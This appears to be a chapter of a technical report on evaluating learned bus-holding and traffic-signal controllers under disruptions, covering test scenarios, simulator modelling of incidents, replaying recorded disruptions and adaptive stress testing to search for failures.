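| Place | Between stops 14 and 15, outbound |
| Onset | 8:10, as a bus arrives |
| Duration | 30 minutes |
| Severity | All lanes closed |
| Number of vehicles | Three buses stopped at the closure |
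| Correlation | Every bus that reaches the closure waits; parallel routes slow down too |
| Warning time | The controller learns of the closure after 5 minutes, but not when it will end |
| Recovery phase | The run continues for 90 minutes after reopening |

The same share of missing trips can produce quite different waits, depending on how correlated the cancellations are. Suppose 20 percent of trips on the 10-minute route do not run and the remaining buses are punctual. If every fifth trip is missing, the average wait rises from 5 minutes to 7. If trips are missing in pairs, it rises to 8 minutes, and if four in a row are missing out of every 20, it rises to 10.

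Warning time affects how much of the loss a dispatcher can avoid. With a fifth of the trips cancelled, the remaining buses can at best run 12.5 minutes apart, for an average wait of 6.25 minutes. A dispatcher can get close to that by respacing the departures, but only if they know about the cancellations before the peak rather than finding out as each bus fails to appear.

Testers can easily cut the recovery phase short by accident. In T-REX, the signal benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues let incidents start as late as 20 minutes before the end of the run. Incidents last 34 minutes on average, so one that starts that late has a 56 percent chance of outlasting the simulation, leaving no recovery to measure. On a bus route, the run should cover at least one round trip after the road reopens, because delays can carry over into the next trip. Line 400 allows only 2 minutes for turning round at one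 terminal and 4 at the other, so a bus delayed by more than that starts its return trip late.

### A test set for one bus route

The scenarios below use the route from earlier examples, with a bus every 10 minutes, two passengers a minute arriving at each stop, 3 seconds of boarding per passenger and room for 120 passengers on each bus.

| Scenario | Setting | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Blockage | Road closed in mid-route for 10, 30 or 60 minutes | Whether the controller slows the buses ahead of the gap and handles the group released behind it |
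| Missing trips | 20% of trips never leave the terminal, scattered or in a row | Whether it adopts a longer target headway |
| Surge | 50, 100 or 200 extra people reach one stop within 10 minutes | Whether it responds to crowding as well as to gaps |
| Vehicle-location outage | Half the buses vanish from the data for 20 minutes | Whether it notices missing data and falls back on something sensible |
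| Ignored holds | Drivers ignore 20, 40 or 60% of holds, evenly or on certain buses only | Whether the plan still helps when only some buses follow it |
| Surge during a blockage | A 30-minute closure, with 50 extra people at the first stop beyond it | Whether two manageable events break the service together |

The three blockage durations pose different problems. A 10-minute closure stops one bus and leaves a 20-minute gap, with 40 people waiting at the first stop beyond the closure. After 30 minutes, three buses are queuing and 80 people are waiting. After an hour, six buses are queuing and 140 people are waiting, more than one bus can carry. Holding the second bus to separate it from the first is the usual response, but it can be the wrong one here because the people who couldn't board the first bus have to wait longer for the second.

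A scenario with missing trips is plausible because the first Chicago pilot ran with a similar share missing. No controller can bring the average wait back to 5 minutes in this scenario, but 6.25 minutes is achievable. Without control, the average wait exceeds that by 0.75 minutes if the missing trips are scattered and by 3.75 minutes if four in a row are missing. A controller can recover much of this loss only at the terminal, so the tester should state whether it may change departure times.

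In a **surge** scenario, the extra passengers should arrive over time, unlike in Wang and Sun's concert test, so that more of them are waiting when a bus is late. If one bus picks up 100 extra people, boarding takes 5 minutes longer, the critical gap in the earlier toy model. With 200, the bus fills up and holding alone cannot solve the problem. Each size is worth testing with and without warning, since an operator usually knows when a concert ends.

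**Vehicle-location outage.** A controller may withstand one kind of communication failure but not another. Phillips, Muñoz and colleagues (2013), in *Limitations in the Implementation of Real-Time Information Control Strategies Preventing Bus Bunching*, simulated a 30-stop route on which buses could not receive holding instructions at ten consecutive stops. Their controller, an optimiser and not a learned policy, kept 85 percent of its benefit, or 97 percent when each bus stored the latest instructions for the stops ahead. But the controller always knew where the buses were, which it would not in a location outage. Argote Cabanero (2014) mathematically analysed GPS malfunctions for a holding method that runs on devices aboard the buses, and found the method resilient. A learned controller would need its own test, with three versions of the outage: the system reports the data as missing, repeats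 old positions, or drops buses without notice. In the third version, the even-headway rule orders an unnecessary five-minute hold.

**Surge during a blockage.** On its own, the 30-minute closure leaves 80 people at the next stop, and the 50-person surge leaves 70 on a normal day. An empty bus could take either group. Together they make 130, ten more than it can carry. Four runs with the same random events show how much the combination adds:

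interaction = L(both) − L(blockage only) − L(surge only) + L(neither)

If the result is near zero, the compound scenario adds no information beyond the separate ones. A large positive value means testing each event alone understates the danger.

### Raising severity until the controller fails

A test at one severity level shows whether the controller passes or fails, but not how close it came to the opposite result. A severity ladder changes one parameter in steps, keeps everything else fixed, and reuses the same random events at each step. The tester records the severity at which the failure event first becomes common and the severity at which the controller starts to do worse than the baseline. If the controller copes with a 30-minute blockage but fails at 60 minutes, the tester tries 45 minutes next.

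Phillips and colleagues built such a ladder for ignored holding instructions, on a simulated route with 15 buses. Their optimiser normally applies half of each hold it calculates. They also tested a version that applies the whole hold and one that uses a simple threshold rule at the terminal. The table gives the weighted total, in minutes, of passengers' waiting time and time spent on held buses. Without control, the total was 13,190.

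| Holds ignored | Standard optimiser | Best of the three versions | Standard optimiser's avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,654 | 8,654 | 0 |
| 30% | 8,990 | 8,990 | 0 |
| 50% | 10,198 | 9,528 | 670 |
| 70% | 11,984 | 10,505 | 1,479 |
| 80% | 14,272 | 11,188 | 3,084 |
| 90% | 16,571 | 12,009 | 4,562 |

When drivers ignore up to 30 percent of the holds, the standard optimiser is the best of the three and loses little performance. It becomes worse than no control at about 75 percent, a figure estimated by interpolation. The version with the simple terminal rule still beats no control at 90 percent, partly because the simulation assumes drivers always obey holds at the terminal. A test at 30 percent alone would have favoured the standard optimiser and not shown that a small change at the terminal protects against the worst cases.

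Control fails much sooner on a second ladder, in which certain buses never hold. The standard optimiser kept 83 percent of its benefit when drivers across the fleet ignored 40 percent of holds at random, but it did worse than no control when six of the 15 buses, also 40 percent, ignored every hold. Phillips and colleagues found that telling the optimiser which buses would not cooperate made headways more uneven in a run with two such buses. Because the optimiser assumes that buses cannot overtake, it also stopped holding any bus with an uncooperative one behind it. Giving a controller more information about a disruption may not help, so it is worth testing as a separate variant.

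Higher levels of disruption are not always harder for a controller. The version that applies whole holds had its best result when drivers ignored 20 percent of them (9,292 minutes, against 9,457 with full compliance). The difference is small enough to be chance, but ignoring some holds could plausibly help because this version tends to overreact. A tester should run a few levels beyond the first failure and a few below it. Levels near the breaking point also need the most repetitions because their results vary most from run to run.

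### Scenarios that developers never see

Developers who can see the test scenarios will improve their controller until it passes them. This is a good use of the scenarios, but afterwards the results no longer measure how the controller handles unexpected disruptions. An evaluator should therefore withhold some scenarios until the developers have frozen the controller.

Reserved scenarios make a stronger test when they include places, durations and at least one whole type of event that developers have not seen. For the route above, developers might receive blockages on the outer half, missing trips and surges, while the evaluator keeps blockages near the terminal, the location outage and the surge during a blockage. Changing only the random seed is not enough. If developers have worked on 30-minute blockages near stop 14, another one with different passengers is almost the same exercise. New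 routes alone are not enough either if the noise on them is familiar, as it was in Wang and Sun's tests.

The evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the file of reserved scenarios in advance, so that others can later check that it hasn't changed. If developers revise the controller after seeing its results on the reserved scenarios, those scenarios become part of the development set and the evaluator has to write new ones. Reporting the gap between results on the visible and reserved scenarios is also useful, because a large gap suggests that the developers tuned the controller to the visible ones.

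### The objection that the choice is arbitrary

The choice of disruptions can make a controller look good or bad, and relying on expert judgement does not remove this problem. In *Evaluation of Risk and Resilience of the MBTA Green Rapid Transit System*, Gorthi (2025) rates the vulnerability of Boston's Kenmore station at 60 percent and Government Center's at 90 percent, based on location, passenger flow, security, potential impact and personal observation. Gorthi gives no formula for combining these factors, so a second analyst could easily arrive at different ratings and a different list of critical stations.

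It helps to publish the selection rule before running the learned controller. The rule might include every type of event that stopped service for more than 10 minutes in the past two years, at the three busiest stops, plus every event that two or more dispatchers named. If a tester enforces the condition that controllers must differ by dropping scenarios in which they all tie, the remaining set exaggerates the differences between them. Dropping those scenarios after seeing the learned controller's results can also favour either that controller or the baselines. It is safer to screen scenarios with the baselines only, and to list those that were dropped and why.

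Coverage is the share of relevant events that the scenario set represents. Wang and colleagues report that, by one such measure, the events from their storm generator covered on average about 72 percent of the real ones. For a bus route, a tester could count a logged blockage as covered if some scenario has a similar place and a duration within a factor of two. Blockages of 10, 30 and 60 minutes would then cover durations from 5 minutes to two hours, but not a four-hour closure. Four parameters with three settings each give 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen scenarios are enough to include every pair of settings. Even with good coverage, a controller can fail between the tested points. IDQN handled a 19-minute blockage but failed in a 29-minute one.

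Random draws help cover disruptions that the tester would not think to include. T-REX draws incidents from stated distributions and also accepts user-defined ones. A transit test can do the same, with the random scenarios drawn after the developers have frozen the controller. Testers should report the random and hand-picked results separately. An average over hand-picked scenarios depends on who picked them and does not measure how often the controller will fail in service, which also depends on how often each event occurs. But even one failure in a hand-picked scenario reveals a weakness if the event could happen and another policy would have handled it.

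## Representing a disruption in a simulator

A scenario that closes a road for 30 minutes specifies only what happens to the road. The simulator must also model how drivers, passengers and dispatchers respond, and when the controller receives information about the closure. Wang and Sun skipped this step when they simulated a traffic accident by cutting the speed of four buses to a tenth of normal.

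### Slow vehicles and a closed line

At 9:09 on 24 September 2019, two trains collided at Sedgwick station in Chicago and closed a section shared by the Brown and Purple Lines for 70 minutes. Mo, von Franque and colleagues (2022) used fare and vehicle-location records to trace the effects in *Impact of unplanned service disruptions on urban public transit systems*. Trains turned back on either side of the closure, and replacement buses started after 19 minutes. The average southbound headway rose from 5 minutes to 15 on the Brown Line and from 5 to 7 on the Purple Line. The two lines recorded 1,141 fewer passenger entries than normal, while the nearby Red Line gained 1,414 and nearby bus stops gained 696. Halfway through the closure, long gaps also opened between trains on the Red Line, although its own track past Sedgwick was clear. Mo and colleagues suggest that the extra passengers slowed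 its trains, or that trains turning back got in their way.

A simulator that only cut train speeds to a tenth of normal would miss most of this. Every train would eventually get through with its passengers aboard, and the Red Line and the buses would run as usual. A tester could tune the speed to match the Brown Line's real average headway, but the controller would then be handling late trains instead of a line cut in two.

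A simple delay is enough to represent many smaller events. The Chicago Transit Authority logged 27,198 incidents in 2019. About 80 percent lasted less than 10 minutes, but about 15 a day lasted longer.

### How T-REX builds an incident

T-REX, the signal benchmark, runs on SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator with no built-in way to model incidents. To simulate incidents, other researchers have lowered speed limits or capacity, which Nguyen and colleagues consider unrealistic. Some have changed the traffic lights, but this cannot block a road between junctions.

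T-REX first draws a road, with equal probability on the artificial grid and in proportion to traffic volume in the German networks. It then draws a point along the road, the number of blocked lanes, a start time and a duration. Durations are exponentially distributed, so a blockage that has already lasted an hour will last another 34 minutes on average, the same as one that has just begun. If real clearance times are more regular, the end of a simulated blockage is harder to predict than the end of a real one.

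T-REX starts a blockage at a set time by placing stationary vehicles across the chosen lanes and moving any vehicle in the way. Nguyen and colleagues first tried to cause collisions by slowing vehicles down, but with that method the blockage began only when suitable vehicles arrived.

Drivers do not consider another route until they know about the incident. They can learn of it in four ways:

| Source | Assumed reach | Assumed timing |
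|---|---|---|
| Radio | 70% of drivers listen; each bulletin reaches half of the listeners who have not yet noticed the news | Every 5 minutes |
| Roadside signs | 40% of roads have one; the effect falls by half at 200 metres from the incident | From 10 minutes after the start |
| Online | 80% of drivers | From 5 minutes after the start, reaching most users within the next 20 |
| Own observation | Any driver | Once the delay on a road exceeds 2 minutes |

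The model treats the sources as independent, so the probability of becoming aware is one minus the probability of missing all four.

The radio and online formulas count only news that arrives while a driver is on a given road, so they can give drivers who leave later a lower chance of knowing about the crash. A trip across the grid takes about 160 seconds. A driver whose trip includes the first bulletin, five minutes after the crash, has about a 37 percent chance of hearing the news by radio or online. For a driver who sets out after half an hour, the chance is about 3 percent, because the news has almost stopped spreading by then. Real drivers would be more likely to know by that time, since many would have seen the news before leaving.

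Drivers who know about the incident then decide whether to turn off:

V = 2.5 × gain + 2.5 × avoided loss − 5

probability of rerouting = 1/(1 + e^(−V))

The gain runs from 0, if the best turn is the usual one, to 1, if it is completely different. The avoided loss is meant to capture the saving in travel cost, here taken as a share of the usual route's cost. A driver who could halve the remaining cost by taking a completely different turn has V = −1.25, which gives a 22 percent chance of taking it. A saving of 100 percent would raise that chance to only 50 percent. The model defines this probability separately for each road, so a driver who stays on course may still turn off later. Drivers who reroute estimate travel times with errors of 1 to 20 percent, depending on the type of driver.

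T-REX slows drivers who continue towards the blockage to 8 km/h once they are within stopping distance, which is about 63 metres at 50 km/h. They then need 28 seconds to cover those 63 metres instead of 5. Because this speed is so cautious, even a one-lane blockage causes long delays for traffic in the open lanes. Near the blockage, T-REX also stops drivers from favouring the right-hand lane and sets three other lane-changing weights to 1, which is already their default in SUMO.

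Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred or assumed the parameters for drivers' awareness and response because no empirical data were available. The model represents a disruption in far more detail than a speed reduction does, but nobody has yet shown that its simulated drivers behave like real ones.

### What a transit simulator has to add

A transit test also needs passengers, a dispatcher and a model of the information available to the controller. *Robust Path Recommendations During Public Transit Disruptions Under Demand Uncertainty* (2022) describes a rail simulator built around a time-ordered list of arrivals and departures. The simulator represents a blockage as a very long stop at the affected stations and adds replacement buses as new entries in the list. Passengers on blocked trains get off at the nearest platform and queue for another route, and anyone who cannot board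 a full train waits for the next one.

A simulator that takes departure times as inputs is convenient for representing rerouting and crowding, but its trains do not stop for longer when the platform is crowded. Bunching depends on that feedback, so to test a holding controller, the simulator would have to calculate each departure from the number of people boarding.

The simulator's overtaking rule also affects how far a disruption spreads. *Bulk Service Queueing for Transit Resilience under Short Random Service Suspensions* (2023) uses a simulation in which no vehicle can leave a station before the one ahead of it, so one extreme delay can spread to several vehicles behind. That is realistic for trains on a single track and for buses queuing at a crash. But a bus can usually pass another that has broken down at the kerb, and there the rule would block the whole route when only one bus should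 be missing. Dong and Gayah's simulator also forbids overtaking at stops, so anyone adding a breakdown to it would need to relax the rule first.

Dispatchers rarely leave a disruption to the holding controller alone. *Predict-then-Optimize Framework for Public Transport Line Redesign under Fluctuating Traffic Conditions* (2026) lists the usual responses, including skipping stops, turning vehicles back early, detours and replacement buses. But turning a bus back makes its passengers get off and wait for another, and skipping a stop leaves people behind. A simulator without a dispatcher exaggerates the gap the controller has to close, while one with a perfect dispatcher can hide the controller's mistakes. A comparison should therefore use the same dispatcher rules for every controller.

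Out-of-date information is easy to overlook because a simulator always has the true positions of its vehicles. The even-headway rule and the learned controller used in Chicago both rely on a prediction of when the next bus will arrive. Suppose a bus is 10 minutes behind its leader, and its follower, normally 10 minutes behind it, is stuck at a closure for 25 minutes. The true headway behind the bus is 35 minutes, so the even-headway rule would hold it for 12.5 minutes before any cap. If the prediction still assumes ordinary running, the predicted headway is 10 minutes and the rule does not hold the bus. The simulator should keep actual and reported positions separate, and give the controller only the reported positions and the predictions based on them.

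### Missing trips and drivers who keep to the timetable

The first Chicago pilot shows why a simulator should model cancellations and driver behaviour. It ran while driver shortages were causing many cancellations on route 81. Before the pilot, supervisors learned of cancellations by phone or radio and could get little or no notice. For the pilot, Rodriguez and colleagues had garage clerks enter cancellations in an app, which then recalculated the recommended departures. A simulator that includes cancellations should therefore specify which trips are cancelled and when the controller learns of each one.

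Supervisors adjusted the departure times of about half of the 158 trips observed. Drivers ignored most of these instructions, but waits still fell:

| Peak period | Trips per day | Average wait (min) | Change in wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 20.7 before, 21.2 during | 7.25 before, 6.62 during | −8.7% |
| Afternoon | 20.9 before, 22.2 during | 8.28 before, 6.63 during | −19.9% |

The afternoon figure somewhat overstates the controller's effect. About 6 percent more trips ran during the pilot, which would have cut waits by about 6 percent even if the buses had been no more evenly spaced. The extra trips do not explain the whole improvement, because afternoon waits averaged 6 to 7 minutes on every day of the pilot, compared with 7 to 9 minutes in the two weeks before, and were also shorter when days with similar numbers of trips are compared. But an additional supervisor was looking after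 only route 81, and the regular afternoon supervisor had been less effective at managing departures than the morning one. The pilot therefore measured the combined effect of the controller, the app and closer supervision.

The drivers' responses also differed from those in training. In the training simulator, drivers who did not fully comply cut the hold short and left too early. In the pilot, when supervisors told drivers to leave 3 to 5 minutes ahead of the timetable, every driver who did not comply left too late, which kept them closer to the timetable. Rodriguez and colleagues call their compliance model a simplified random process and recommend a more realistic one.

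One simple alternative is to give each simulated driver a weight between 0 and 1 and set:

departure = scheduled time + weight × (instructed time − scheduled time)

If a driver with a weight of 0.25 is scheduled to leave at 8:10 and instructed to leave at 8:06, the driver leaves at 8:09. Keeping the same weight for a driver all day would also reproduce the persistent non-compliance that was so harmful in the simulations by Phillips and colleagues.

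### Which behaviours deserve detail

More behavioural detail means more parameters to estimate and slower runs. *Assessing extreme flood impacts on urban rail transit* (Bi, 2026) tested which behaviours affected the results of a flood simulation for London. The model covers 15 rail lines and 443 stations and uses demand from a typical weekday in 2019, about 5.3 million trips. Official flood maps determine which stations and tracks close in floods expected once in 30, 100 and 1,000 years. The simulation starts at 17:00 and advances hour by hour until the whole network has reopened, with up to 15 emergency crews pumping out water.

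Passengers take the fastest route still open. If their station is flooded, they can walk up to 1 km to another, and they give up on rail if the delay would exceed 30 minutes. The table shows what happened to the journeys planned between the start of each flood and full recovery, as percentages calculated from Bi's counts.

| Outcome | 30-year flood | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
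| Usual route still open | 71.8 | 69.1 | 59.2 |
| Different route between the same stations | 8.9 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| Journey using an alternative station | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| No route available | 18.9 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Delay over 30 minutes | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Rerouting accounts for 8.3 percent of journeys on average, and alternative stations for about 1 percent or less. If walking routes are assumed to be more direct, 255 stations have a nearby alternative instead of 196, but still only 0.4 to 1.8 percent of journeys use one. About 98 percent of unmet demand arises because no route exists, and 2 percent because of excessive delay. Bi concludes that large-scale flood tests should prioritise rerouting and can treat the other two behaviours more simply.

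That conclusion depends on the scale of the event. When a flood closes dozens of stations, a limit on acceptable delay hardly matters because most affected passengers have no route at all. In a 30-minute blockage on a bus route, nearly everyone can still complete the journey, so the number who give up waiting could matter a great deal.

Bi's model also leaves out buses, so it counts people without a rail route as unmet demand. At Sedgwick, a third of the 2,110 people whom Mo and colleagues observed using alternatives took a bus. In a second incident, on Chicago's Blue Line, where no other rail line was close by, most passengers turned to buses. For someone testing a bus controller, those passengers are the demand surge. Bi's method is therefore more widely useful than the ranking of behaviours. A tester can switch off one behaviour at a time, rerun the scenario, and keep only the behaviours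 that change the result.

### Replaying a recorded disruption

Wang and Sun checked their simulator only against ordinary operation, so the high correlations they found are not evidence of how it would behave with a road closed. Correlation also ignores constant errors, so the journey-time correlation would be just as high if every simulated journey took ten minutes too long.

A better check is to replay a well-documented disruption. The tester enters only what came from outside the model: where and when the line closed, when it reopened, which trips the operator cancelled and what the dispatchers did. The simulator then has to produce the consequences. In a replay of the Sedgwick collision, the Brown Line's headway should roughly triple, the Purple Line's should grow by about two minutes, and gaps should open on the Red Line partway through.

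Three comparisons matter most for a holding or dispatching controller:

- **Gaps**: the headways at several points along the line, including the longest, since an average can hide one very long gap.
- **Loads**: the number of people on each vehicle and the number left behind.
- **Recovery time**: how long after reopening the headways take to return to their normal range and stay there.

Mo and colleagues define normal conditions using recent days that fall on the same day of the week and had no incident nearby. They treat a difference of more than two standard deviations from normal as significant. A return to within two standard deviations can also mark the end of recovery.

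Passengers did not tap their cards on the replacement buses, and some tapped in at closed stations before leaving again, so fare data alone are not enough to determine passenger loads. The duration can also be uncertain. The published account of the Blue Line incident gives start and end times of 8:14 and 12:09, which are 3 hours 55 minutes apart, but a duration of 4 hours 9 minutes. A replay should take its times from the control centre's log.

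A recorded disruption is also only one possible outcome of many chance events, so the tester should run the replay many times and check whether the record falls within the spread of simulated results. A tester who adjusts parameters to match one incident needs a second incident to test them. The two Chicago incidents would make a demanding pair because Mo and colleagues estimate that the network kept 73 percent of its capacity for the affected journeys in the Sedgwick incident, but only 9 percent in the Blue Line one. A good match validates the simulator only under the dispatching used during the incident. Testers need pilots like the one on route 81 to learn how drivers would respond to a learned controller's instructions.

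### Ranges instead of single values

Some parameters will remain uncertain after any replay, and small changes in them can have large effects. Raising the constant in T-REX's rerouting formula from −5 to −3 increases the chance that the driver in the earlier example turns off from 22 percent to 68 percent. Nguyen and colleagues have no data favouring either value.

The tester can instead give each uncertain parameter a plausible range, draw a few hundred combinations, and run every controller on each with the same random events. The parameters should vary together because their effects can combine. If more drivers hear about a closure and a larger share of them reroute, the parallel roads may fill up and delay buses far from the crash. But setting every parameter to its worst value at once may produce an impossible scenario. *Robust Path Recommendations* addresses a similar problem in modeling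 uncertain demand by limiting total demand as well as the demand for each journey, so the worst case concentrates passengers on critical journeys instead of raising every flow to its maximum.

Representing a disruption also means accounting for the simulator's rules. For example, how the simulator handles stuck vehicles may have affected max-pressure's rank in the signal studies.

The choice of controller depends on whether the ranking holds, even if the predicted waits vary widely. Suppose a learned controller beats the even-headway rule in 190 of 200 combinations, and drivers follow fewer than a third of its instructions in all ten losses. The 95 percent win rate depends on the ranges the tester chose, so it is not the probability that the learned controller will do better in service. The ten losses are more useful because they show that compliance needs to be measured. Drivers on route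 81 followed 35 percent of instructions, which would leave the operator little margin.

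## Searching automatically for failures

A scenario written by hand contains only events that someone thought to combine. A search algorithm can look for other combinations by running the simulator many times and adjusting the disturbances according to how close each run came to failure. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first used on aircraft collision avoidance software, looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail.

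### The objective and the reward

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes the search as a loop. At each time step, the search algorithm chooses a disturbance, the simulator applies it, and the controller under test reacts. The simulator then returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. The search needs only three simulator functions, which reset the simulation, advance it by one step and check whether it has ended. Because the search treats the controller as a black box, it can test a neural network and a written rule in the same way.

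If a₀, a₁ and so on are the disturbances, s is the state of the simulator and E is the set of failure states, the objective is:

maximise log P(a₀) + log P(a₁) + … + log P(aₜ), subject to sₜ being in E

Maximising this sum is the same as maximising the product of the probabilities. To steer the search towards it, Koren and colleagues use a reward with three cases:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
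| The run has reached a failure | 0 |
| The run has reached its time limit without a failure | −α − βf(s) |
| The run is still going | −g(a) − ηh(s) |

The constant α is a large penalty for ending without a failure. The term f(s) measures how far the run was from failing, which distinguishes a near miss from an uneventful run. The term g(a) penalises unlikely disturbances, h(s) is an optional hint at each step, and β and η are weights. The paper recommends a g(a) proportional to log P(a), but g(a) has a minus sign in front of it, so it has to be −log P(a) for likely disturbances to score better.

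### A short search on a bus route

Take the earlier route with a bus every 10 minutes, where each extra second of headway adds a tenth of a second of boarding at the next stop. The search follows one bus for ten stops while the bus in front keeps time. A late bus can make up 30 seconds per stop by skipping its slack. The controller under test is the even-headway rule with holds of up to two minutes, and the failure event is a headway of 15 minutes or more in front of the bus. At each stop the search picks one option from each row:

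| Disturbance | Options and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| Link delay | None (0.9), 1 minute (0.095) or 3 minutes (0.005) |
| Arrivals | Usual number (0.95) or 20 extra people (0.05) |
| Location report from the bus behind | Missing with probability 0.001 if the last report arrived, or 0.8 if it did not |

Suppose α is 1,000, βf(s) is the number of seconds by which the longest headway fell short of 15 minutes, and h(s) is unused. The search might try these five runs:

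| Disturbances chosen | Longest headway (min:s) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10:00 | −1,302 |
| One 3-minute delay | 12:30 | −1,157 |
| 1-minute delays on eight links in a row | 15:43 | −19.2 |
| 3-minute delays on the first two links | 15:15 | −10.7 |
| Three missing reports in a row | 15:00 | −7.8 |

The second run doesn't fail, but its better score leads the search to try longer delays. In the last run, nothing delays any bus, but the missing reports cause the mistaken holds described earlier, which leave the bus midway between two buses that are 30 minutes apart.

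The last path has a probability of about 1 in 2,500, which makes it about 18 times as likely as the two long delays, at 1 in 44,000. It is also more useful to a developer, because a rule to stop holding vehicles when data were missing would have avoided the failure. After the two long delays, no controller could have kept the headway below 15 minutes with only 30 seconds of recovery per stop.

The ranking depends heavily on the disturbance model. If reports went missing independently, three in a row would have a probability of about 6 in 10 billion, and the search would rank that path last of the three failures. If a long delay on one link raised the chance of another on the next link to one in ten, the two long delays would become slightly more likely than the missing reports. A model that draws every delay independently therefore causes the search to miss crashes. A better model treats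 the crash itself as a disturbance, with its own probability and duration.

Dividing delays into a few classes also keeps the ranking of failures from depending on the unit of time. With continuous delays, the search adds up log probability densities, whose values change with the unit, so switching from seconds to minutes can reorder two failures that take different numbers of steps.

### Near collisions between aircraft

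The most thorough published test of the method was on prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) defined failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The pilots always obeyed instructions, but only after five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones.

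ACAS X came as compiled software that hid its internal state, so the search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing the manoeuvres. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same flight, so the search can return to a promising moment and try a different continuation. Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 iterations from each of 100 starting positions for two aircraft and found near collisions from 18 of them. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations, they found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. In a separate comparison with two aircraft, random sampling found none in the same computing time.

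Some failures showed how the software and the pilots' delays interact. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the first instruction but before the pilot responded, so the instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the other. In some of the three-aircraft cases, all three received conflicting messages and flew on at the same climb rate. The developers already knew about this problem, which shows that the search can find a real weakness without being directed to it.

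Lee and colleagues also searched for cases in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. This differential search runs two simulators from the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. It rewards failures in the first and penalises failures in the second, while still favouring likely paths. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and, with the roles reversed, 39 on which only TCAS failed. For a bus route, the second simulator could run the even-headway rule or the previous version of the controller, which would steer the search away from closures that no controller can handle.

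### Choosing a search method

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) compares the main families of search algorithms. The table covers the four most relevant to transit.

| Method | How it chooses disturbances | What it needs | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Draws them at their normal probabilities | A simulator | When failures are rare |
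| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a statistical model to past scores and tries promising values | A score for each complete run | With many disturbances or many runs |
| Tree search | Branches off from promising earlier runs | Exact replay of earlier runs | When runs are long |
| Reinforcement learning | Learns which disturbance to choose in each situation | Usually the simulator's state at every step | When simulations are slow or training is unstable |

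Random search is a sensible first step because it is simple and measures the failure rate directly. On the example route, it would produce three missing reports in a row about once in 200 trips, but two consecutive long delays only once in about 4,400. Bayesian optimisation suits a scenario with a few settings, such as the place, start and duration of a blockage, especially if each run is slow. It is poorly suited to choosing three disturbances at each of 45 stops, or 135 per trip. Tree search and reinforcement learning suit that problem better because they build up the trip step by step.

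*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compares these last two methods in a simulation of a car approaching a crossing at 25 miles an hour. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. The table gives the number of simulator steps each method used.

| Pedestrians | Tree search, average per run | Reinforcement learning |
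|---|---|---|
| One, starting near the road | 4.9 million | 0.8 million |
| One, starting further back | 18,500 | 800,000 |
| Two | 16.1 million | 1 million |

Koren and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs less than 1 percent as many steps as tree search. They get this figure by multiplying the tree search averages by 100, to represent the runs needed for confidence in the result, and even then it doesn't hold for the second case. In that case, a single tree search run took less than a fortieth as many steps as reinforcement learning, probably because the pedestrian hardly had to change course to be hit. The tree search count also stops at the first collision, whereas reinforcement learning kept searching for a likelier one. Reinforcement learning found likelier collisions in all three cases, partly because tree search could not remove small, unnecessary sensor errors.

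In the first and third cases the pedestrian was to blame, so the car's designers had nothing to fix. In the second, the car had ignored a pedestrian who was about to step into the road. Koren and colleagues recommend counting only collisions for which the car is responsible as failures. For a bus controller, the equivalent is a long gap between buses that a baseline controller would have prevented.

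### Has anyone searched a transit controller this way?

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied adaptive stress testing to bus holding, train dispatching or traffic signals. Two recent papers on signals come close. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) tests a learned controller under varying traffic demand but does not search for failures. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) studies an attacker who sends false vehicle reports, so it addresses security rather than which accidents are likely.

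The closest bus study, *Efficient Mitigation of Bus Bunching through Setter-Based Curriculum Learning* (Shah, Tran and Tang, 2024), uses an adversary for training. A second neural network, the setter, adjusted the simulator's difficulty while a controller learned. At every time step there was a 1 percent chance of a delay to a randomly chosen bus, and the setter chose the length of the delay. After about 5,000 steps it mostly chose zero, so it largely stopped causing delays. Training without the setter gave slightly better final results.

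Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) describe the most recent transport application in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. They trained a search algorithm to steer several ships towards one with a collision avoidance system. They report that they could make the trained search work against another version of that system. This would be useful for transit, where every controller update requires new tests.

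### A likely path is not a failure rate

The probability of the most likely failure path is an upper limit for any other single path, but the total probability of failure can be higher. On the example route, the path with reports missing at the first three stops has a probability of 1 in 2,500. The same outage can begin at any of eight stops and coincide with other small delays, so about 1 trip in 200 has three missing reports in a row.

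The share of searches that find a failure isn't a failure rate either. Lee and colleagues' search found near collisions from 18 percent of its starting positions. When a later version of ACAS X was tested in nearly six million random encounters from the same traffic model, the probability of a near collision was about 0.017 percent, roughly a thousand times lower. To estimate a rate, a tester can use the failures as a starting point for importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for that increase.

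### The same failure again and again

A search that has found one kind of failure tends to keep refining that kind. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) show that adaptive stress testing of a pole-balancing controller settled on one way of making the pole fall. They trained several search policies together to cover different kinds of failure. In the aircraft study, the 28 failures of ACAS X alone came from only 10 starting positions.

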